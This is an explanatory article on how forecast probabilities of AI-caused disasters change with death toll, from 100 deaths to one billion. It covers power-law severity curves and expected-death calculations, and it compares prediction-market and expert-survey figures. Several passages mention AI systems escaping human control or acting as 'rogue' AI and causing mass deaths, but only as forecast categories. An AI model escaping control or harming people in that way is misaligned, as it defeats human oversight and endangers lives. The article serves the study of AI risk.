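# How forecasts of deaths caused by AI change with the size of the disaster, from 100 deaths to one billion

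## How to read a curve of death tolls against probability

A faulty AI control system might bring down one aircraft, while a pathogen designed with AI, or an AI system that escaped human control, might kill a large part of humanity. Some forecasters therefore estimate the probability that AI will cause a disaster that kills at least 100 people, at least 1,000, at least 10,000, and so on up to one billion. The probability falls as the death toll rises, and how steeply it falls determines whether the largest disasters make up a negligible part of the danger or nearly all of it.

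Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* is one of eight questions that differ only in the number of deaths. Manifold is a prediction market, a website where users buy and sell shares in possible answers, mostly with play money, so that the price of a share can serve as a probability. In April 2025 the prices implied a 78% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 100 people before 2040, and a 7% chance that one would kill at least one billion. The probability is only about eleven times smaller for a toll ten million times larger.

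The questions' pseudonymous creator, scrooge mcduck, explained in *scrooge mcduck's shortform* on the forum LessWrong that markets on human extinction carry little information, because nobody who bets on extinction and wins will be alive to collect. A market on 1,000 deaths can still pay out, and several such markets for different death tolls trace a curve whose slope may be informative even where no single price is.

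### The severity curve

A severity curve shows, for each death toll, the forecast probability that an event kills at least that many people by a stated date. The death toll runs along the bottom of the graph and the probability up the side. The death toll named in a forecasting question is its threshold, and a set of questions that differ only in their threshold is a threshold series.

Engineers have long drawn such curves for dams and chemical plants. They call them FN curves, where N is the number of fatalities. Britain's Health and Safety Executive commissioned *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* to compare the frequency and severity of fatal accidents on railways, on roads and in the air. A textbook chapter, TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, builds an FN curve from two possible accidents. The first kills 10 people and has a probability of 1% per year; the second kills 100 and has a probability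 of 0.1%. The curve is at 1.1% for tolls up to 10, 0.1% for tolls from 11 to 100, and zero beyond that. The area under it is 0.2, which is also the expected number of deaths per year, the sum of each toll multiplied by its probability. Each accident contributes 0.1. The expected number would also be 0.2 if the second accident were impossible and the first were twice as likely, which is a good reason to look at the whole curve.

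A severity curve can never rise as the toll grows, because a disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Actual forecasts sometimes break this rule. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post, noted that traders in one thinly traded set of Manifold questions had put 55% on at least 1,000 deaths and 56% on at least 10,000.

The probability that the death toll falls between two thresholds is the difference between the probabilities of reaching each one. Manifold's traders put 16% on the deadliest AI disaster before 2040 killing at least 100 million people and 7% on it killing at least one billion, which implies a 9% chance that the toll falls between those two numbers. Where the curve is flat, forecasters have put no probability on that range of tolls.

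### Powers of ten and the power law

Both axes of the graph need a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold step takes up the same length. If the bottom axis were one metre long and ended at one billion deaths, an ordinary scale would put one million deaths a millimetre from zero and 100 deaths a ten-thousandth of a millimetre from zero, which is too close to read. A logarithmic scale gives the step from 100 to 1,000 deaths as much room as the step from 100 million to one billion. The probabilities need the same scale because they can range from tens of percent to one in many millions. On such a graph, a probability of 0.1% looks close to 10% because it is only two steps down, and the area under the curve no longer equals the expected deaths.

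A double logarithmic scale, with both axes in powers of ten, also shows a power law as a straight line. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, the physicist Mark Newman contrasts quantities that have a typical size, such as human height, with quantities that don't, such as city population. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town. City sizes plotted on these axes fall close to a straight line.

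The economist Robin Hanson applied the idea to disasters. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, gives the chance of an event with severity S above a level s as

P(S > s) = k × s^(−a)

where k is a constant that sets the height of the line and a, the tail exponent, sets its slope. Every tenfold rise in deaths divides the probability by 10^a. The factor is the same everywhere on the line: if a disaster has already killed 1,000 people, its chance of reaching 10,000 equals the chance that a disaster with one million dead reaches ten million. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail, the tail being the part of the curve that covers the rare, very large tolls.

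Small differences in the exponent, which look like slightly different slopes on a chart, lead to very different probabilities at one billion deaths, because one billion is seven tenfold steps above 100. With an exponent of 1, each step divides the probability by 10, and all seven divide it by ten million. With 0.5, each step divides it by about 3.16, and all seven by about 3,160. With 0.15, each step divides it by about 1.41, and all seven by about 11. If the chance of at least 100 deaths is 78%, the chance of at least one billion is about 1 in 13 million with an exponent of 1, 1 in 4,000 with 0.5 and 7% with 0.15.

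Published exponents follow two conventions, which are easy to confuse. Many papers give the exponent for the probability of a toll of exactly x, which Newman shows is always one higher than the exponent for a toll of at least x (the tail exponent). *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) reports 2.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks using the "exactly x" convention, so the tail exponent is 1.4.

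### Where the expected deaths lie

The range of tolls can be divided into tenfold bands, such as 100 to 1,000 deaths and 1,000 to 10,000. Each step up multiplies the deaths by 10 and divides the probability by 10^a, so a band's contribution to expected deaths is 10^(1−a) times that of the band below. If the exponent a is 1, every band contributes the same amount. Contributions shrink from band to band when a is above 1 and grow when it is below 1, by a factor of 3.16 per band at an exponent of 0.5 and about 7 at 0.15.

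As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance of one disaster that kills at least 100 people, and the exponent is 0.5. The lowest band, from 100 to 1,000 deaths, then contributes about 22 expected deaths. The band from 100 million to one billion has a probability of only about 1 in 15,000, but it contributes about 21,600 expected deaths, or 68% of the total for all seven bands.

Hanson concludes that if a type of disaster has an exponent below 1, a society willing to spend anything on its small instances should spend far more on the very largest. He says this applies only if the power law still holds at death tolls nobody has observed, and much of the disagreement about AI is over conditions of this kind. He also allows that the conclusion is weaker where preparing for small events has its own benefits, and that stopping small wars and plagues may be the best way to stop large ones.

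Taken literally, a curve with an exponent of 1 or less implies an infinite expected toll, because each further band adds at least as much as the last. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, warn that many familiar statistical results fail or reverse in such cases. For example, the average of past events stays low for a long time and then leaps when a huge one arrives. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a related problem for insurers covering losses caused by AI agents. Pooling many policies normally makes an insurer safer, but if a single loss can dwarf all the others, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums.

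A death toll cannot exceed the number of people alive, as *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) points out for pandemics. This cap makes the expected toll finite, but it is so far above nearly every observed event that the data look the same with or without it. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) therefore call the infinite mean "apparent" in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*.

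How the curve behaves near the cap is a separate assumption, and it can change the expected deaths substantially. One option is to count every disaster whose toll would exceed the world population as killing everyone, which concentrates probability at the cap. Another is to cut the curve off at the cap and spread the excess probability over the smaller tolls. In the invented case above, with the population rounded to eight billion, the first option gives about 179,000 expected deaths, and half of them come from a 1-in-89,000 chance that everyone dies. The second option removes that half. Taleb and Cirillo prefer a third option, which avoids an abrupt drop at the cap. They stretch the scale smoothly so that the cap moves to infinity, fit the tail on that scale, and then convert the result back.

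The choice has an even larger effect on estimates for extinction. Hanson extended a power law for war deaths in two ways. He found roughly a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an event that kills everyone under a hard cut-off, where the strength of the disaster alone determines who dies. The chance fell below 1 in 3 million under a soft cut-off, where people differ a lot in their ability to survive. The two versions give nearly the same probabilities for tolls far below the size of the population, so no record of ordinary wars could show which is correct.

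### Three shapes

A power law is only one possible shape for a severity curve. The table gives invented examples that all start from a 10% chance of at least 100 deaths.

| Shape | 100 deaths or more | 1,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 1 million or more | 1 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin (exponential) tail | 10% | 4.1% | 0.0005% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 10% | 3.2% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
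| Two-humped | 10% | 4.7% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the exponential case, each additional 1,000 deaths divides the probability by about 2.7. A small increase in deaths therefore lowers the probability only modestly, but going from 10,000 deaths to one million takes 990 such divisions. Disasters of this kind have a typical size and almost never exceed it by much.

The two-humped distribution puts much of the probability on small tolls, much on near-total ones and little in between. In this example, 9 of the 10 percentage points come from disasters with a thin tail and the last one from a disaster that kills nearly everybody. A severity curve can only fall or stay level, so the two humps appear as a drop, a long flat stretch and then a steep drop at the far right. scrooge mcduck, who thinks some sort of power law is the sensible starting point, describes the rival expectation as a curve so spiky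 that it is almost binary.

Which shape is more plausible depends on the mechanism behind the disasters. According to *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012), a power law suggests that large and small events share one mechanism, so that a catastrophe is a small event that did not stop growing. The paper uses the name "dragon-kings" for extreme events that lie above the power-law curve because some process amplifies them. One example is a computer model of blocks joined by springs and dragged across a surface. When the springs are loose, the slips come in all sizes, but when they are stiff, the blocks tend to move together, and slips of the whole system become far more common than the frequency of smaller slips would suggest.

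The power law and the two-humped curve in the table give similar probabilities up to 10,000 deaths, so experience of small disasters could not rule out either. At one billion deaths, their probabilities differ by a factor of about 300.

### How often, and how bad each time

So far the examples have allowed for one disaster at most. In reality there may be several, and a severity curve then mixes two things: how often disasters happen and how many people each one kills. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, separate them with a standard tool of insurance mathematics, the compound Poisson process:

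X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Events arrive at random at a steady average rate, and N(t) is the number that have occurred by time t. Each Z is the loss in one event, drawn independently from the same distribution, and X(t) is the total loss by time t. The expected total is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss per event. A disaster that kills 100 people once a year on average and one that kills 10,000 once a century on average therefore both cause 100 expected deaths per year, though they require very different precautions.

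The same multiplication works at any threshold. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), a paper on insuring cyberattacks, multiplies the yearly number of events by the share that a fitted power law puts above a given size. Dividing one by the result gives the average number of years between events above that size. With this method, the paper estimates that a loss ten times that of the MOVEit breach, the largest in its data, would occur about once every 28 years.

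Forecasting questions usually ask for the chance of at least one event rather than the expected number of events. If m disasters above the threshold are expected, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m). The two numbers are almost equal for rare events but differ for common ones, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. An expected 1.5 disasters gives a 78% chance of at least one, and doubling the expected number to 3 raises the chance only to 95%. This flattens the left end of a severity curve. If 1.5 disasters of at least 100 deaths are expected and the tail exponent for the deaths in each is 0.19, the chance of at least one disaster with a billion deaths is about 7%. A straight line between the two ends of the curve would then give an exponent of 0.15 instead of 0.19.

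The simplest version of the model assumes that losses follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. Carpenter and colleagues also give a more general version that requires only a finite average loss and some technical conditions. The average number of deaths must be finite because deaths can't exceed the human population. The harder requirement is that someone must know enough about what could go wrong to specify the losses. Carpenter and colleagues list four kinds of AI catastrophe, including failures of critical infrastructure and the release of new pathogens, and note that each may have its own loss distribution.

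When several kinds of disaster feed one curve, their expected numbers add up at every threshold, and the kind with the heaviest tail accounts for most of the largest disasters. Suppose infrastructure failures with at least 100 deaths are a hundred times as common as pandemics of that size, but have an exponent of 1, compared with 0.3 for pandemics. Pandemics would then be about six times as common as infrastructure failures at a threshold of one million deaths, and about 800 times as common at one billion. A forecaster who knows nearly everything about the disasters that dominate the left end of such a curve could therefore still know almost nothing about those at the right end.

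## What forecasters say at each death toll

Most forecasts of AI disasters cover only one or two levels of severity. They also differ in which deaths they count, by what date, and whether financial losses can count in place of deaths. Manifold's series on disasters before 2040 is the only one that runs from 100 deaths to one billion with the same wording throughout.

### The Manifold series

In April 2025, the Manifold prices were 78% for at least 100 deaths, 60% for 1,000, 36% for 10,000, 29% for 100,000, 25% for one million, 18% for ten million, 16% for 100 million, and 7% for one billion. Nine people had traded on the ten-million question.

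For a disaster to count, AI must be the main cause and must have done something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement. A disaster does not count if the AI was correctly following the orders of someone authorised to give them, so an army that killed 10,000 people with autonomous weapons working as intended would not settle any of the questions as Yes. The death toll includes all deaths from a single fault, even over many months, and later deaths from lasting damage such as a poisoned atmosphere, but it does not combine deaths from unrelated disasters. Financial losses do not count.

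One trader asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus, and scrooge mcduck, who created the markets, had not decided. In *The curve of AI death*, the post that introduced the series, scrooge mcduck leans towards counting such a pandemic if the AI's contribution explains how infectious and lethal the virus is, and against counting it if the laboratory's staff made an obvious blunder or had a poor safety record. In the same post, scrooge mcduck calls synthetic plagues a massive risk. A trader who expects engineered pandemics to cause the largest tolls is therefore betting partly on how scrooge mcduck will rule.

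A companion series has the same wording but a deadline of 2029. Its traders gave a 56% chance of at least 10,000 deaths, which is hard to reconcile with the 36% for the same toll in the series that runs to 2040, since any disaster that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one.

Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities instead of trading shares, received a proposal for a similar series. *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously, cause at least the following …* listed five thresholds from 100 deaths to one million, with a deadline of 2050. In December 2024 it was still waiting for a moderator's approval and had no forecasts.

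### Two points from the newest expert survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey the institute repeats in waves. The respondents are AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered two death tolls, one near each end of the severity curve.

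The lower one is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens, comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the experts' 62% gives overall chances of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These products of medians only roughly reflect what the respondents believe, but they allow a comparison with questions that have earlier deadlines.

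The respondents most often had infrastructure failures and cyberattacks in mind. Either could cause $100 billion in damage and kill hardly anyone, so the 62% is not the probability of 50 deaths.

The upper point is a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That is now over 800 million people, and financial losses don't count towards the definition. The institute asked for forecasts under two possible futures. If progress by 2030 is slow, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. Because each forecast assumes one of these futures, combining them into a single number requires an estimate of how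 likely each future is.

The speed of progress matters less for catastrophes from other causes. In the rapid case, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of any kind by 2100 at 15%, and the chance of one caused by AI at 10%. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total danger to AI in the rapid case and about 30% in the slow one.

### Small disasters, in deaths or dollars

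Several other questions cover the smallest death tolls, and nearly all of them accept economic damage in place of deaths. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction …* requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of economic damage, in 2021 dollars. In January 2025 the community forecast was 80%, based on 136 people, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 67% to 85%. A malfunction means that the AI system behaved unexpectedly, which excludes a terrorist's successful use of AI and a weapon that works as designed.

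A second Metaculus question has the same deadline and the same restriction to malfunctions, but a higher threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. The community forecast in December 2024 was 25%, from only 37 people, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 8% to 60%. By October 2025 the community forecast had risen to 40% with 41 forecasters, while the question with the lower threshold stayed at 80%. A related question, dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country …* (2023), concerned disasters widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The community gave that a 1% chance, and it did not happen.

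Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* counts each death as $10 million of damage, so an incident with 50 deaths and $500 million of other losses would also qualify. The incident must follow directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output. In October 2025 the market had 71 traders, far more than the other Manifold markets described here. Its traders put the chance at 25% by the end of 2026, 45% by the end of 2027 and 71% by the end of 2030.

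The two crowds roughly agree with each other, and both are far above LEAP's 16% by 2031. If the answers depended mainly on deaths, LEAP's figure should be the highest of the three, because its minimum death toll is lower (50 instead of 100). The gap is probably due partly to the cost thresholds, since an incident that costs $1 billion is much easier to imagine than one that costs $100 billion. But Manifold's traders also gave a 78% chance of at least 100 deaths before 2040 in the series that ignores money, so they seem to be more pessimistic than LEAP's panel about small disasters in general.

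### One million deaths

In October 2024 the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that various kinds of catastrophe would directly kill more than one million people in any single year of the following ten. It gave AI a 10% chance, below war (23%) and natural pandemics (22%). The categories overlap, so a biological weapon that an AI invented and an army used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war.

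Six members gave figures for AI of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group combined them by converting each probability to odds and taking the geometric mean, which gives low answers more influence than a simple average does. The simple average is 17% and the median is 13%. One forecaster reached 40% by putting the chance of superintelligent AI within ten years at about 40%, and the chance of one million deaths at 70% if it arrives and 20% if it does not. Both of these last two estimates include wars fought with AI. This forecaster's answer would presumably have been much lower if the definition had covered only AI systems that escape control.

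Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* uses such a definition. The AI's actions must be unexpected, its operators must not have been able to predict them, and incidents in which operators knew of the risk and ignored it do not count. In February 2026, with eight traders, the prices implied a 15% chance before 2040. The Manifold series, whose wording also covers foreseeable recklessness, had 25% for the same toll and deadline. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few traders it could easily be chance. The rogue AI market also had only 22% on "never", which implies a 78% chance of one million deaths from rogue AI before 2100, far higher than any other forecast discussed here.

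The largest expert survey to use a million-death threshold is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They divided AI risk into 24 categories, and each expert rated only the categories they knew about, so that between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, the experts distributed 100 points over five levels of harm that it might cause in the next five years:

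- negligible, with no more than minor injuries
- minor, with serious injuries but no deaths
- substantial, with 1 to 99 casualties
- severe, with up to one million deaths
- catastrophic, with more than one million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence

Assuming organisations and governments add no new precautions, forecasters gave an average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 of 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the two highest averages fell to 12%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

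Deaths are only one of the study's ten scales of harm, however. A $100 billion financial loss, a total surveillance state or the global collapse of democracy also counted as catastrophic, according to survey materials from the MIT FutureTech research group, which ran the study with the University of Queensland. Experts had to choose the highest level that any kind of harm would reach. Even with precautions, they gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe and inequality and unemployment 11%, but probably few of them expected either to kill a million people by 2030. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless reported that experts saw a 20% chance of AI becoming dangerously capable with weapons or doing harm on a scale that "could kill millions".

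The 24 percentages can't be added to get the chance that at least one of the catastrophes occurs, because dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons overlap heavily. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that overall chance.

### A tenth of humanity, and extinction

The 10% threshold in LEAP comes from an earlier exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts, argued over them in teams and wrote down their reasons. Hadshar described the AI results in a post written with the institute. The tournament's questions covered only deaths, not financial loss.

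The 88 superforecasters' median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. The 30 AI experts' medians were much higher, at 0.35%, 5% and 12%. The tournament also covered extinction, which it defined as the human population falling below 5,000. For the same three years, the superforecasters' medians for extinction were 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%, and the experts' were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%.

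The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so they rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The 20% of superforecasters who did this best gave lower probabilities than the rest, 1.82% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 0.088% for extinction. But superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they may be good at guessing each other's answers without being any better at predicting the future.

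The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures are best read as a record of what forecasters thought at the time. Still, its experts' forecasts of 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100 are close to the 5% and 10% that LEAP's experts gave in 2026 for a future of rapid progress. The low forecasts of 2022 came partly from doubts that powerful AI would arrive. When the organisers later told participants to assume human-level AI by 2070, the superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

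Hadshar cites an even older survey, conducted by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in 2008. It estimated a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill one billion people by 2100, and the same chance that it would cause extinction.

Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe from Metaculus requires combining linked questions, called the Ragnarök series. Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10% …* (2018) was at 35% in October 2025, with 413 forecasters. It covers all causes and measures a fall in population, so births during the five years offset some of the deaths. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) gives the share of such catastrophes that an AI failure would cause, which was 25% in August 2025 and 27% in October. Multiplying 35% by 27% gives a chance of about 9% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. The middle half of forecasters put AI's share between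 10% and 50%, which would give a chance between about 4% and 18%.

Two more questions in the series have forecasts from December 2024. Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century, when will it happen?* (2019) had a median of 2036 and a one-in-four chance of a date after 2051. The other, also from 2019, gave a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity, though the middle half of its 241 forecasters ranged from 13% to 86%. Combined with the 9%, this implies about a 4% chance that AI kills nearly everyone by 2100. lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 …* (2024), which asks about extinction more directly, had a lower forecast of 2%, from 76 forecasters. Its threshold is stricter, since killing 95% of humanity would still leave about 400 million people alive.

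Individual forecasters disagree widely about the largest disasters, which medians don't show. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger examined each other's arguments. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, from which humanity would never recover, at 20% by 2100, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

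Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans …* has an unusually short deadline and requires all the deaths to occur within three months. Its seven traders put the probability at 5% in March 2025. LEAP's experts gave at most a 1% chance to a catastrophe by 2030 with twice the death toll, though their question allowed five years for the deaths to occur.

### The forecasts side by side

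The table is in order of the minimum death toll. "Series" stands for the eight Manifold questions with identical wording.

| Minimum toll | Source and date | Deadline | What counts | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion | Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP), May–June 2026 | End of 2050 | AI-driven event | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| 100 deaths | Manifold series, April 2025 | Before 2040 | One disaster, AI at fault, authorised orders excluded | 78% |
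| 100 deaths or $1 billion | Metaculus, October 2025 | Before 2032 | Malfunction only | 80% |
| 100 deaths or $1 billion | Manifold, October 2025 | End of 2030 | Direct result of AI's actions or output | 71% |
| 1,000 deaths | Manifold series | Before 2040 | As above for the series | 60% |
| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Metaculus, October 2025 | Before 2032 | Malfunction only | 40% |
| 10,000 deaths | Manifold series | Before 2040 | As above | 36% |
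| 100,000 deaths | Manifold series | Before 2040 | As above | 29% |
| 1 million deaths | Manifold series | Before 2040 | As above | 25% |
| 1 million deaths | Manifold, February 2026 | Before 2040 | Rogue AI only | 15% |
| 1 million deaths in one year | Samotsvety, October 2024 | Within ten years | Includes misuse and war | 10% |
| 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | Saeri and colleagues, September–November 2025 | 2030 | Includes misuse, war, and loss of rights or democracy | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |
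| 10 million deaths | Manifold series | Before 2040 | As above for the series | 18% |
| 100 million deaths | Manifold series | Before 2040 | As above | 16% |
| 5% of humanity | Manifold, March 2025 | Before 2030 | Deaths within three months | 5% |
| 10% of humanity | Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP), May–June 2026 | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Deaths within five years | Experts, slow progress: 0.08% / 1% / 2%; rapid: 1% / 5% / 10% |
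| 10% of humanity | Hadshar (XPT), 2022 | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Deaths within five years | Superforecasters: 0.01% / 0.73% / 2.13%; experts: 0.35% / 5% / 12% |
| 10% fall in population | Metaculus, October 2025 | 2100 | AI failure | About 9%, from two questions |
| 1 billion deaths | Manifold series | Before 2040 | As above for the series | 7% |
| Fewer than 5,000 survivors | Hadshar (XPT), 2022 | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Caused by AI | Superforecasters: 0.0001% / 0.03% / 0.38%; experts: 0.02% / 1.1% / 3% |
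| Fewer than 5,000 survivors | lbiii, October 2025 | 2100 | Caused by AI | 2% |

### How the wording moves the numbers

The probabilities in the table do not fall steadily from top to bottom, because the rows differ in more than the death toll.

Forecasts for 1,000 deaths vary visibly with how the question defines the cause. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* counts misuse and weapons, and requires only that an official report or a major news organisation name AI as a primary cause. It also counts the cumulative deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. Its six traders had it at 73% in February 2026. The series, which excludes authorised military use, was at 60% despite a deadline four years later. The malfunction question on Metaculus was at 40%, with an earlier deadline but with $200 billion of damage as an alternative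 to the deaths. This is the order one would expect from the definitions, but the questions also have different deadlines and different small crowds, so nobody can say how much of the 33-point gap between highest and lowest is due to the definitions.

The effect is largest in Saeri and colleagues' comparison of their results with the XPT's. Their experts gave a catastrophe by 2030 a probability of up to 21.5%, while the XPT's medians for the same year were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The 21.5% figure is about 60 times the top of that range and more than 2,000 times the bottom. They point out that their definition was more lenient, partly because it required one million deaths instead of 800 million.

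The death toll alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In the Manifold series, the probability falls from 25% for one million deaths to 7% for one billion, a factor of less than four. If forecasters' probabilities generally fall about that slowly, something else must explain most of the gap, but the Manifold series may not be representative.

Financial loss is probably the most important of the many other candidates, because $100 billion is not far beyond the losses that already occur. Saeri and colleagues first planned a threshold of $10 billion, but raised it when pilot testing showed that some risks already caused more damage than that each year. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Not all of these losses are due to AI, but they show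 how a risk could reach the catastrophic level with few or no deaths.

Another difference is that Saeri and colleagues report averages, while the XPT and LEAP report medians. A minority of very worried experts can pull an average up, and Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. For example, changing only the method of combining Samotsvety's six numbers moves the result from 10% to 17%. The experts in the Delphi study also rated only risks in their own fields, where they may be more concerned than outsiders, and some had nominated themselves.

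A change in opinion between 2022 and 2025 could explain part of the gap, and LEAP makes it possible to check. It dates from 2026, has the same deadline of 2030 and counts only deaths. Its experts gave no more than 1% under rapid progress and 0.08% under slow progress. The Delphi study's highest figure is more than 20 times the rapid-progress figure and about 270 times the slow-progress one. Newer information about AI cannot account for a gap of that size. The rest comes from some mixture of the death toll, the money, the averaging and the choice of experts.

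## What the shape of the forecasts implies

Manifold's eight questions differ only in the death toll, so differences in wording cannot explain the slope of their curve. The exponent for each tenfold step is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of one price to the next. In the first step, the price falls from 78% to 60%, a ratio of 1.3, so the exponent is 0.11.

| Deaths in the worst disaster | Chance of at least the lower figure | Exponent of the step to the next threshold | Chance of a toll in this band | Chance in this band on a straight line | Minimum expected deaths |
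|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 78% | 0.11 | 18% | 23% | 18 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 60% | 0.22 | 24% | 16% | 240 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 36% | 0.09 | 7% | 11% | 700 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 29% | 0.06 | 4% | 8% | 4,000 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 25% | 0.14 | 7% | 6% | 70,000 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 18% | 0.05 | 2% | 4% | 200,000 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 16% | 0.36 | 9% | 3% | 9 million |
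| 1 billion or more | 7% | none | 7% | 7% | 70 million |

The straight line is a power law through the first and last forecasts. The minimum expected deaths for each band are the chance that the death toll falls in that band, multiplied by the smallest toll in the band.

The exponents range from about 0.05 to 0.36 and average 0.15. Even on the steepest step, from 100 million to one billion deaths, the probability falls only by a factor of 2.3. The curve is nearly flat between 10,000 and 100 million deaths, where the probability falls from 36% to 16% as the toll rises ten-thousandfold.

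Converting the prices into expected numbers of disasters, which unlike the prices are not capped at 100%, raises the exponents of the first two steps to 0.22 and 0.31 and changes the others by about 0.02. After this conversion, the curve falls moderately up to 10,000 deaths, is almost flat from there to 100 million, and falls moderately again up to one billion.

If the worst AI disaster before 2040 kills at least 100 people, the prices imply a 9% chance (7% divided by 78%) that it kills at least one billion. The implied chance rises to 28% if the worst disaster kills at least one million people, and to 44% if it kills at least 100 million. There may be several disasters, and these figures apply only to the worst one. With 1.5 disasters of at least 100 deaths expected, the chance that any given one kills at least one billion is closer to 5%.

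### Two humps and one large number

Of the 78 percentage points, 42 lie between 100 and 10,000 deaths. The next four bands, which cover tolls up to 100 million, hold only 20, and the top two hold 16. Traders' forecasts therefore form a mild version of the two-humped distribution, somewhere between the power law that scrooge mcduck takes as a starting point and the nearly binary curve of the rival view.

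The 7% at the top is weak evidence for a second hump, because that band includes every toll above one billion and a pure power law would also leave a lump of probability there. The band below it, from 100 million to one billion, is better evidence, since it has 9% where the straight line would give 3%. But that 9% depends heavily on one price. If the price for 100 million deaths were 12% instead of 16%, the band just below that threshold would have 6% and the band just above it 5%, and most of the upper hump would be gone. These markets have so few traders that one person could move the price that much.

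Such details affect the expected number of deaths much less. Counting every disaster at the lower edge of its band gives about 79 million expected deaths, 88% of them from the top band. Disasters that kill fewer than 100 million people account for about a third of one percent of the total.

Using the lower edge of each band understates the tolls, but the top band still accounts for most of the total under other plausible assumptions. If each disaster falls in the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale, and the top band ends at eight billion, the total rises to about 227 million and the top band's share is 87%. The share falls below half only under odd assumptions, such as that disasters in the second-highest band all kill close to a billion people and those in the top band never kill more than a billion. The top band's share would then be 43%, and nearly all of the rest would come from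 the second-highest band.

So anyone who trusts these prices and wants to minimise expected deaths should focus almost entirely on disasters that kill at least 100 million people, even though such a disaster is well under 50% likely and smaller ones are likely. The total is therefore only as reliable as the price for one billion deaths. Halving that price alone would cut the minimum number of expected deaths from 79 million to 48 million.

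### Whether other surveys have the same slope

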